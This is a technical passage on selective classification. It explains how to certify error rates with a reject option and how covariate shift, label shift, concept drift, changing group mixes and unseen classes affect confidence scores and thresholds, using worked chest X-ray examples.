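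They calibrated on about half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest, using softmax confidence and δ = 0.001. A top-5 prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five most likely ones, and a top-1 prediction counts only if the network ranks the right class first.

| Network and task | Guaranteed error rate | Test coverage | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
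| ResNet-50, top-5 | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16, top-5 | 2% | 54% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, top-1 | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, top-1 | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |

The guarantee for each target holds with 99.9% confidence. The test error rates are close to the targets because, with thousands of accepted calibration images, the bound is only slightly above the observed rate. The top-1 results show how much a strict target can reduce coverage on a harder task.

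The argument for the guarantee has a weakness: it applies the binomial bound to each step as if the threshold were fixed in advance, but the thresholds are themselves calibration scores, and the search picks each one after seeing the errors at the previous step. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) also takes thresholds from calibration scores, but it fixes the candidate ranks beforehand, divides δ among all of them, and counts only the cases strictly above the one that sets the threshold. Given that score, the cases above it behave like independent draws from the accepted population, so the binomial bound applies.

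### A worse ordering certifies less

When a score ranks errors near the top, its error bound is higher at the same coverage, so the classifier must reject more inputs to meet a target error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a 92.9% accurate ResNet-18. It compared softmax confidence and entropy with the distance from an input's feature vector to the average feature vector of its predicted class, and also combined the signals with logistic regression. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting errors and the test coverage certified at a 5% error rate.

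| Score | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Neither 250 nor 500 images were enough to certify the target using the distance score. Combining distance with the two confidence scores gave worse results than using either confidence score alone. The 5,000 test images ranked most certain included 8 errors when ranked by softmax confidence, 34 when ranked by the combination and 48 when ranked by distance.

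The correction was strict because Gogulapati required his bounds to hold at once for all 315 combinations of 5 scores, 21 thresholds and 3 calibration sizes. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or 220 with one. With 250 calibration images, a score can therefore meet this requirement only if there are no errors in the top 68% of its ranking, or only one in the top 88%.

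Even softmax confidence needed some luck to accept 175 images without an error. Its test error rate at 70% coverage was 0.61%, so this would happen only about one time in three. For distance, with a test error rate of 2.24% at that coverage, the chance is about one in 50. The table's entries for 250 images come from a single calibration sample, and another sample could easily have produced no certificate for any score. The gap at 1,000 images is stronger evidence that a worse ordering reduces coverage.

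The correction also explains why the certified rules performed much better than their guarantees required. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule based on softmax confidence had a test error rate of 2.1% against a target of 5%.

The comparison used one training run, one data set and one simple distance measure, which ignores correlations between features. Its results provide little evidence about the Trust Score or the Δ scores. ShiftGuard also includes no test on shifted data.

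### Small calibration sets

Balaji studied certification with scarce labels, using scores that predict whether a language model's solution to a maths problem is right. Each of the seven models had between 67 and 158 calibration problems. When the target error rate was three quarters of the model's own, the standard procedure with 20 corrected thresholds produced a certificate in only 10% of trials, and its average coverage was 5%.

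Testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes the correction less conservative. The procedure tests thresholds chosen in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient, each with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. A very strict threshold accepts too few cases to pass even without errors, so starting there would end the test immediately. Balaji therefore starts at a threshold expected to accept enough cases. This raised average coverage from 5% to 16% and the share of trials with a certificate from 10% to 28%.

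A valid procedure can still issue certificates that are usually wrong. The guarantee limits how often a bad certificate appears among all possible calibration samples, including those for which the procedure issues no certificate and rejects everything. If it issues a certificate in 20% of samples and δ is 10%, up to half of the certificates could be wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of samples and was wrong in 69% of those cases. The true error rates typically exceeded the target by only 4% to 12% of the target's value.

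The hospital can reduce this risk by estimating how likely a certificate is before it pays for labels. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target. When he tested thresholds in a fixed order, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 produced a certificate in most samples of about 200 problems, and with about 500 problems it covered half of the solutions. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to certify half of the solutions.

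## What a change in the data does to the score and the threshold

A certified error rate is no longer guaranteed after a shift. The kind of shift determines whether the threshold or the ranking fails, and whether the hospital can notice the failure without new labels.

### New inputs with the same labels

Suppose the hospital knows the exact probability that each label is right and accepts a label when that probability is at least 0.80. Half of the accepted X-rays have a probability of 0.95 and half have 0.80, so the error rate among them is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 12.5%. The hospital promises its doctors this error rate. Then a new clinic starts sending patients who are harder to diagnose, and the proportions among accepted X-rays become 10% and 90%. The error rate is now 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 18.5%.

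The score still works, because every probability is still exact and the ordering is still the best possible. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 also still minimises the expected loss, since it compares the expected loss from answering with the rejection cost for each X-ray separately. The promised error rate no longer holds because an error rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs. To get back to 12.5%, the hospital would have to reject eight of every nine X-rays scored 0.80, which would leave only 20% of the X-rays that its old threshold accepts.

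With exact probabilities, the hospital could detect the problem without labels by averaging 1 − p over the accepted X-rays, which gives an expected error rate of 18.5%. The error rate cannot exceed 20% under any covariate shift, because no accepted X-ray has a higher chance of error than that. A threshold of 0.875 would keep the error rate below 12.5% for any mix of X-rays, but before the shift it would have rejected half of the X-rays that the hospital could have answered within its target.

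Neither safeguard works with badly estimated probabilities, and a shift tends to make the estimates worse. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose one answer from a list of options. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for their smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was 0.018 on ordinary test data, 0.108 on bank customers' requests and 0.114 on financial tweets. On both the requests and the tweets, even the most confident 5% of the model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. These two datasets also had longer lists of options, so the change was harsher than pure covariate shift.

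Some papers use "covariate shift" more broadly. Heng and Soh, for example, require only that the input distribution changes while the set of possible labels stays the same. A change in class frequencies also meets that definition, but it causes different problems.

### New class frequencies

When the classes become more or less common, even probabilities that were exact in training become wrong. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. Let r_y be the new frequency of class y divided by its frequency in training. Then

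new p(y|x) = r_y · old p(y|x) / Σ_k r_k · old p(k|x)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) times p(y). If the X-rays within each class look the same as before, p(x|y) has not changed, so only the class frequency needs replacing. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Medical studies often recruit equal numbers of patients with and without a disease. Suppose a network trained on such data gives a patient a probability of 0.85 for the disease, and the hospital uses it in a population where 5% have the disease. The ratios are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for "disease" and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for "no disease". The corrected probability of disease is

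0.85 × 0.1 / (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1.9) = 0.085 / 0.37 = 0.23

With a threshold of 0.80, the uncorrected system would have returned "disease". The corrected one predicts "no disease" with a probability of only 0.77, so it refers the patient to a doctor.

The correction can also reorder predictions. The classifier originally predicts "no disease" for another patient, with probability 0.60. The correction raises this to 0.97, so a prediction that was less certain than the first patient's now ranks far above it. With two classes, applying a separate threshold for each class to the old scores gives the same decisions as correcting them. The hospital would answer "disease" when the old probability of disease is at least 0.987, answer "no disease" when it is at most 0.826, and reject in between.

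### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The hospital may not know how common the disease has become. Saerens and colleagues compare two ways to estimate this from unlabelled patients. One uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose it predicts "disease" for 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, and on new patients it predicts "disease" 14% of the time. If π is the share who have the disease, then

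0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.14

and π is 5%. With more classes, this becomes a system of equations with one unknown per class.

The other method uses the full probabilities. It starts from the training frequencies, corrects every patient's probabilities with the formula above, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate of the frequencies. It then repeats the correction and averaging with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, used here to search for the frequencies that make the new data most likely.

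Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes and 20 measurements per example. They trained a small network on 500 examples of each class, then varied the share of the first class in test sets of 1,000. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share | Estimate from error rates | EM estimate | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, EM correction | Accuracy, true shares |
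|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 34.4% | 33.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM gave better estimates at the extremes, although the estimates from both methods erred towards the training share of 50%. A statistical test for a change in frequencies was significant in all ten runs at every altered share and in none of the runs at 50%.

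These figures measure accuracy at full coverage, which is a lenient test for a system with a reject option. At a true share of 10%, the patient with an original probability of 0.85 should get a corrected probability of 0.39 for the disease. The EM estimate of 14.7% gives 0.49 instead. The predicted label is "no disease" either way, so accuracy is unaffected, but the certainty of that label falls from 0.61 to 0.51. Near the threshold, an error of this size would change whether the system answers.

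Estimating class proportions without labels can fail even if each class looks the same as in training and no new class has appeared. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) adds the condition that the classes' input distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose X-rays of mixed infections looked exactly like an even mixture of bacterial and viral X-rays. Unlabelled images from a ward full of mixed infections would then be indistinguishable from those from a ward with half bacterial and half viral cases, however many were collected.

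The corrected probabilities are also only as good as the original ones. A hospital that has estimated the frequency ratios can instead retrain the classifier with those ratios as weights on the training examples, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes.

### The same input with a different label

Suppose a new guideline tells doctors to count a certain faint shadow as pneumonia, when they used to count it as harmless. The X-rays are the same, but the right label for some has changed. If one accepted X-ray in ten shows such a shadow, and the classifier's accuracy on these falls from 95% to 30%, the error rate on accepted X-rays rises by 6.5 percentage points.

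No score computed from the X-rays alone can detect this change. Softmax confidence, the logit margin and the distance to stored examples are all functions of the image, so each gives an image the same value before and after the guideline. Coverage and any alarm that monitors the incoming images also stay the same. In general, when p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not, nothing computed from the inputs changes, so detecting the difference requires labels.

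The literature on changing data streams calls this real concept drift, and a change in the inputs alone virtual drift. Drift detectors usually need true labels, which are scarce and expensive. Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) monitor a network's uncertainty instead, in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*. This can work when real drift comes with inputs that make the network less certain, but it would miss the change caused by the new guideline.

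Drift can also make a score that used to rank predictions well rank them badly. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the predictions removed at each step are on average no more accurate than those that remain. He tested this on film ratings split by date. When he used the number of past observations as the certainty score, it violated the condition three times, as often as random rejection did. This number can be high even for a user whose taste has changed, since the system may have hundreds of their old ratings. Scores based on ensemble disagreement or on how recent the data were violated the condition only once or twice. Doku stresses that recalibrating the threshold does not repair a score that measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Distance to stored examples looks vulnerable in the same way, because an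 X-ray's closeness to many old ones is no evidence that their labels are still current.

### Rejection while the model keeps learning

A classifier that keeps receiving labels can follow real drift, and rejection may help while it catches up. Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing (2018) tested this in *Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection*, using models that predict each input's label, then receive the true label and update. Most of the models were nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are closely related to the prototype classifiers in LVQ. They differed in their rules for keeping past examples. Each of the k nearest neighbours has a weight of one over its distance, and the certainty score is the predicted class's share of the total weight. If two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 are labelled "pneumonia" and a third at distance 2 is labelled "no pneumonia", the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

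The first experiment used two rectangles of points, one per class, that moved through each other and swapped sides. A nearest-neighbour model with a fixed-size memory rejected more points during the overlap, and its accuracy among accepted points rose. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, was surprisingly accurate but hardly benefited from rejection.

Three nearest-neighbour models and an adaptive random forest were compared on 12 data sets, seven with real drift and five with virtual drift. Rejecting 10% of the inputs raised accuracy by an average of 3.2%, and rejecting 20% raised it by 5.6%. The smallest gains were about 1%, and the largest was 10%. On a stream of photographs of outdoor objects, the accuracy of the best nearest-neighbour model dropped suddenly, and its rejection rate rose at the same time. With a threshold that accepted 80% of the stream, accuracy on the accepted photographs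 showed no notable drop.

Fischer and Wollstadt later wrote that this work showed a fixed threshold does not significantly improve performance under drift. That is true of the perceptron, but not of the other four models. The design of the experiments is a better reason for caution, because Göpfert and colleagues chose thresholds to accept a given share of the whole stream, and a hospital couldn't work out such a threshold until the stream had ended. Their models also received the true label of every input, including those they rejected, so the results don't apply to a classifier that stays fixed.

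The score also had a weakness, because it equals 1 whenever all k neighbours have the same label, however far away they are. Many inputs got this maximum value, so the models could not reach perfect accuracy by rejecting inputs. Göpfert and colleagues suggest adding absolute distance to catch outliers, and leave to future work thresholds that adapt to the drift.

### A different mix of groups

A classifier can be accurate overall and still do badly on one group of patients. If that group's share of the data grows, the overall error rate rises even though nothing has changed within any group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that rejection often makes this problem worse, even though one might expect the classifier to be less certain about patients it handles badly.

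The study used five data sets in which networks are known to rely on a misleading cue. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients, whom a hospital most needs to find. Each combination of label and cue formed a group.

| Data set | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage falls |
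|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion in X-rays | Tube or other support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | Rises slowly |

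Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%, but accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The main results use softmax confidence, and Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed score, which is the certainty score when the prediction is correct and minus the certainty score when it is wrong. They call it the margin, but it is not the logit margin. A threshold τ rejects every prediction whose signed score lies between −τ and τ, leaving correct predictions above τ and wrong ones below −τ. Accuracy on the remaining predictions improves only if the threshold rejects a larger proportion of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones.

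Suppose the signed scores of each group follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean signed score | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

When the mean is −0.5, confident errors are more common than confident correct answers, so raising the threshold lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including Gaussians, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily otherwise. This result fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't explain Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where worst-group accuracy started above 50% but the signed scores had a long tail of confident errors.

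The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when every group improves. Jones and colleagues compared each system with a reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. If 95% of patients belong to the first group in the table and 5% to the second, this reference would raise accuracy on the smaller group from 60% to 85%, while the actual threshold raises it only to 68%. The real classifiers also did substantially worse than the reference on their worst groups.

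The table also shows that a change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate at a fixed threshold, with little change in coverage to warn of it. If 5% of patients belong to the group with a mean of −0.5 and the rest to the group with a mean of 1, 7% of accepted predictions are wrong and coverage is 52%. If the smaller group grows to 30% of patients, 23% of accepted predictions are wrong and coverage is 48%.

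### Remedies for group disparities

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This made accuracy at full coverage much more equal across groups. Rejection then improved accuracy on the worst group in all five data sets, at close to the rate of the even-handed reference. But the method requires a group label for every training example, and a hospital may not know in advance which groups matter.

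Other methods change the reject rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) enforces fairness constraints together with a chosen rejection rate for each group, and treats rejection as a way to make a classifier both fair and accurate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that balances rejection regions across groups. The 2026 paper objects that such work usually checks only broad groups and that a confidence threshold rejects most often in the smallest subgroups.

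Even with equal accuracy among accepted patients, the system could be unfair, because rejected patients may wait longer or get a different standard of care. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related point that passing uncertain cases to a human is not neutral when the uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Jones and colleagues leave unequal coverage to future work.

### Before fresh labels arrive

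Collecting new labels is the most general fix, but it takes time. SHIFT-JEV can be used both before and after the labels arrive. It certifies a separate threshold for each regime, meaning each population of inputs with its own labelled data. It uses half of a regime's calibration data to fit an error predictor and propose thresholds, and the other half only to test those thresholds with binomial bounds. If later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the selective risk stays within the target with 90% confidence, but this guarantee does not cover unfamiliar populations.

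Until labels are available, the system relies on alarms. A distance alarm accumulates evidence that the inputs' internal representations are unusually far from the reference data. A predicted-label alarm compares the predicted labels in the last 50 decisions with their usual frequencies. Saeed and colleagues tested these on simulated streams in which all inputs after a certain point came from a shifted source. The distance alarm detected at least 97% of changes to a new subject area or to requests outside the known classes, usually within about a dozen inputs. Neither it nor any of the confidence-based alarms detected changes in class frequencies, because each input still looked ordinary. The predicted-label alarm detected 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 decisions. Its false alarm rates on unchanged streams were 6% and 10%, above the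 intended 5%. Since predicted labels depend only on the inputs, this alarm would also miss a new guideline.

After an alarm, the system switches to a conservative threshold, which is the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two stand-in shifts. The next table compares this system with one that keeps a fixed threshold. The target error rate is 10%, and the last column gives the share of simulated streams that exceeded it.

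| Data after the change | Model | Coverage, fixed and switched | Error rate, fixed and switched | Streams over target, fixed and switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | Smaller | 18%, 9% | 27.3%, 9.9% | 98%, 44% |
| General-knowledge questions | Larger | 67%, 59% | 16.0%, 12.5% | 100%, 84% |
| News with very unequal classes | Larger | 94%, 86% | 8.6%, 5.5% | 20%, 0% |
| Requests, half outside the known classes | Smaller | 14%, 5% | 7.2%, 8.6% | 20%, 38% |

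Switching usually helped, but it left many streams over the target on general-knowledge questions and made the results worse on the out-of-scope requests. The two systems also used slightly different certainty scores, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

Two scores with almost the same AURC differed in how often they exceeded a target error rate. On the smaller model, the largest option probability had an AURC of 0.229 on shifted data, and a learned error predictor had 0.228. With thresholds certified on the same data for a 10% error rate, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests using the largest probability and in 5 using the learned score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the largest probability does not transfer between tasks with different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes the number of options into account. Applying the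 stricter of the two certified thresholds to every input, with no alarm, gave even fewer violations, 3 of 27 on the smaller model and 2 on the larger. The team found this rule only after analysing the results, so it still needs testing on other shifts.

### Renewing the threshold with labelled data

When a labelled batch arrives, SHIFT-JEV uses most of it to update the model and reserves 160 examples to certify a new threshold. It deploys the updated model only if that model does significantly better on other held-out examples without losing much accuracy on earlier regimes. An update changes the scores, so the thresholds for earlier regimes also need certifying again. The table gives the results after all the updates, for a 10% target and a single training run.

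| Data | Smaller model, coverage | Smaller model, error rate | Larger model, coverage | Larger model, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Requests, half outside the known classes | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Bank customers' requests | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets | 1.2% | 40% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

The benefit was greatest for the set in which half the requests fell outside the known classes. The updated models answered none of these requests when the threshold was certified only on the original tasks. The smaller model's accuracy on the bank customers' requests rose from about 19% to 56%, but no threshold met the target, so the system still rejected all of them.

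On the tweets, the smaller model made 2 errors in 5 answers and the larger made 6 in 22. These error rates are high, but they come from very few answers. A threshold that accepts so few tweets is very unlikely to have passed certification, which at 90% confidence requires at least 22 accepted examples without an error. More likely, the system wrongly assigned some tweets to another regime and applied that regime's more lenient threshold. Correct labels for the new population would not prevent this mistake.

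Saeed and colleagues conclude that 160 examples are too few for reliable certification. For a 5% target, even 400 test examples from the original tasks were usually too few to certify any threshold, and in most runs the system rejected every input.

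## Inputs from classes absent from training

Suppose the hospital's classifier sorts chest X-rays into "healthy", "pneumonia" and "tuberculosis", and patients start to arrive with a lung disease absent from its training images. None of the three labels is right for these patients, so the classifier should reject their X-rays. The obvious tool is an out-of-distribution detector, a score designed to separate inputs like the training data from other inputs, in this case those from classes absent from training.

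### Why detecting outsiders is not enough

A perfect detector of inputs from unseen classes would still accept every X-ray from a known class that the classifier gets wrong. A reject rule has to separate correct predictions from both kinds of input, so Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, put them in the same group. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already argued for treating the two problems as one, and reported that every method it compared worked only for a specific type of unknown input.

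Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine sets of inputs from outside those classes, ranging from photographs of closely related classes to medical images and random noise. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. ViM combines this score with the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data.

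| Score | Known-class errors accepted | Outsiders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |

The better score depends on how common unknown-class images are. The network misclassified 19% of the known-class images. With 1,000 known-class and 200 unknown-class images, softmax confidence would accept about 186 wrong answers and energy about 203. With 1,000 of each, the totals would be about 532 and 486. If all wrong answers are equally bad, energy is better only when unknown-class images make up more than about 30% of the inputs.

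A detector that also responds to covariate shift can discard inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a classifier of brain recordings, some of them altered by resampling at 200 Hz. Accuracy was 80.5% on ordinary recordings and 67.5% when the test included altered ones. A detector called SITN raised it back to 80.7% but accepted only 49.5% of the recordings. These figures suggest that about half of the recordings were altered. If so, the detector rejected nearly all the altered recordings, although the classifier was right on about 54% of them. Rejecting inputs by softmax confidence removed more than 10% of the mixed recordings and barely improved accuracy. Using both scores gave the highest accuracy.

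### The optimal rule for errors and outsiders

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended the losses behind Chow's rule to derive the best rule for rejecting both outsiders and known-class inputs likely to be mislabeled. For a known class, a wrong label still has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. For an outsider, answering has a loss of u and rejecting has a smaller loss of v. The share of outsiders among all inputs is π, and the densities of known-class inputs and outsiders at x are p_in(x) and p_out(x). If x belongs to a known class, the chance that its label is wrong is r(x).

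Answering and rejecting then contribute these amounts to the expected loss at x:

answering: (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) u

rejecting: (1 − π) p_in(x) c + π p_out(x) v

The system should answer when the first amount is no larger than the second. Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) and rearranging gives

r(x) + (u − v) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ c, where g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The density ratio g is high where outsiders are common relative to known-class inputs. If there are no outsiders, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) reached the same two-part form in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They also pointed out the opposite special case, in which errors on known classes carry no loss and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

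Suppose a fifth of the X-rays show the new disease, every wrong label has a loss of 1, and every rejection has a loss of 0.2. Then (u − v) · π/(1 − π) is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the system should answer when r + 0.2g is at most 0.2.

| X-ray | r | g | r + 0.2g | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.05 | answer |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.42 | reject |
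| Apparently clear but unfamiliar | 0.03 | 3 | 0.63 | reject |
| Slightly doubtful in both respects | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.24 | reject |

A rule that used only r, with a threshold of 0.2, would accept the unfamiliar X-ray, and one that used only g, with a threshold of 1, would accept the ambiguous one. Both would wrongly accept the last X-ray. About 13% of X-rays like it show the new disease, and the label is wrong on 12% of the others, so 23% of the answers would be wrong. The two risks have to be added together, because this X-ray would be accepted even by a rule that required it to pass both tests.

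Softmax confidence alone is not enough to calculate the sum. Suppose an X-ray has a 60% chance of showing the new disease, a 38% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of each of the other two labels. A classifier trained only on the known classes should give pneumonia a probability of 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. That probability is accurate for the training population, but "pneumonia" would be wrong 62% of the time for X-rays like this one. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on softmax confidence gives the same decisions as the best rule.

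The rule is the theoretical reason for combining a probability score with a distance score. One minus softmax confidence estimates r. If outsiders are spread evenly over the input space, g rises as the training density falls, which tends to happen farther from the training data. However, g is not itself a distance, so adding a raw distance to softmax confidence doesn't reproduce the rule. For example, when feature vectors are Gaussian around a class mean, the density is proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so raising d from 4 to 8 multiplies g by about 7.4.

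A hospital that can't quantify the losses can instead require the system to accept at least a given share of known-class inputs and at most a given share of outsiders. Franc, Prusa and Paplham prove that the best score under these limits still has the form r + μg, for some constant μ. In a synthetic example, the system had to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of outsiders. No threshold on r alone could meet both limits. The density ratio g alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known-class inputs, and the best sum gave 13.3%.

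Heng and Soh use a ratio that compares the densities of correct and wrong predictions, and it counts labels given to outsiders as wrong predictions. With the losses in the table, this is enough, because r + 0.2g is at most 0.2 exactly when the overall chance of a wrong label is at most 20%. The two-part rule is better when labeling an outsider does more harm than an ordinary error, or when the hospital must estimate the two risks from different data.

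### Estimating the density ratio

With a sample of outsiders, the hospital can train a second classifier to distinguish them from training images. If the hospital uses equal numbers of each and the second classifier gives an X-ray a probability s of being an outsider, then g = s/(1 − s). For example, if s = 0.375, then g = 0.6.

Pure samples of outsiders are rare, but a hospital can easily record unlabelled X-rays while the system is in use. This recording mixes known diseases with the new one. A classifier trained to distinguish recorded X-rays from training images estimates the ratio of their densities, which is h = (1 − π) + πg, where π is now the share of outsiders in the recording. So

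g = (h − (1 − π)) / π

If π is 20% and h is 0.92, g is 0.6. If the hospital wrongly believed that π was 15%, it would calculate g as 0.47.

The share π can be estimated from X-rays that could only show known diseases, because g is 0 for these and h therefore equals 1 − π. Narasimhan and colleagues use a set of such inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead learn π together with the second classifier. When a fifth of the recorded X-rays are outsiders and the two samples are equally large, even an ordinary X-ray has at most a 1/1.8 = 56% chance of having come from the training set. A standard sigmoid can output values up to 1, so their method, POSCOD, uses a sigmoid with a lower ceiling, learns the ceiling from the data and calculates π from it. This requires that the outsiders cannot be described as a mixture that includes ordinary inputs.

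They tested POSCOD with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using unlabelled mixtures in which half the images came from unknown classes. They averaged the error rate on accepted known-class images with the share of unknown-class images accepted, plotted this average against the share of known-class images accepted, and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Across five sets of unknown-class images, the mean area, multiplied by 100, was 12.7 for softmax confidence, 14.5 for the estimated density ratio and 5.8 for their weighted sum. However, the unknown-class images in each test came from the same dataset as those in the training mixture, although the images themselves were different, so POSCOD had information about them that softmax confidence lacked.

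### When the real outsiders differ from the sample

A second classifier trained on images of knees may learn to recognise knees but still give X-rays of a new lung disease a low g. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch with a network trained on CIFAR-100. One of their rules uses a g learned from a mixture of ordinary images and outsiders. Another uses no outside data and replaces g with a quantity based on the size of the feature vector.

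In one experiment, the outsiders in the training mixture were random photographs, and those at test time came from other datasets. In a second, the training and test outsiders came from the same dataset. The table shows the area under a risk curve that weights accepting an outsider three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified input. Lower values are better.

| Outsiders at test time | Different outsiders in training: no outside data | Different outsiders in training: learned g | Same dataset in training: no outside data | Same dataset in training: learned g |
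|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.223 | 0.289 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.226 | 0.209 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.294 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.318 | 0.218 |

The rule without outside data did better than the learned ratio on four of the five sets with different outsiders, but worse on four of the five with outsiders from the same dataset. Comparisons are safest within one experiment, because results for the rule without outside data also changed between experiments, even though it never uses such data. Both rules beat softmax confidence in every row, so even using a mismatched sample was better than ignoring outsiders.

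Working without outside data is also risky, because the stand-in for g may be poor. In tests on ImageNet, a version based on the residual reduced the area from 0.218 for softmax confidence to 0.149 when the inputs from absent classes were images of colorectal tissue. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected to mislead classifiers, it increased the area from 0.325 to 0.378.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses synthetic data instead of real out-of-distribution inputs. In one test on text, at 80% coverage, its method rejected 60% of out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 34% for DICE, an existing detector. Like methods that use real examples, it may work less well if the out-of-distribution inputs it later receives don't resemble the ones it was built with.

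### Why training data alone cannot be enough

Suppose two hospitals have identical training images. In the first, the new disease often produces X-rays like the apparently clear but unfamiliar one in the worked example, so g is 3 for such images. In the second, it never does, so g is 0. The best rule rejects these X-rays in the first hospital and accepts them in the second. A learning method that uses only the training images must produce the same rule for both hospitals, so its rule is wrong in at least one of them, however many training images are collected.

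*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for detecting outsiders. Franc, Paplham and Prusa extend it to the joint problem. Unless the candidate rules all accept the same inputs, no method that uses only training data can reliably get close to the best of them for every possible distribution of outsiders.

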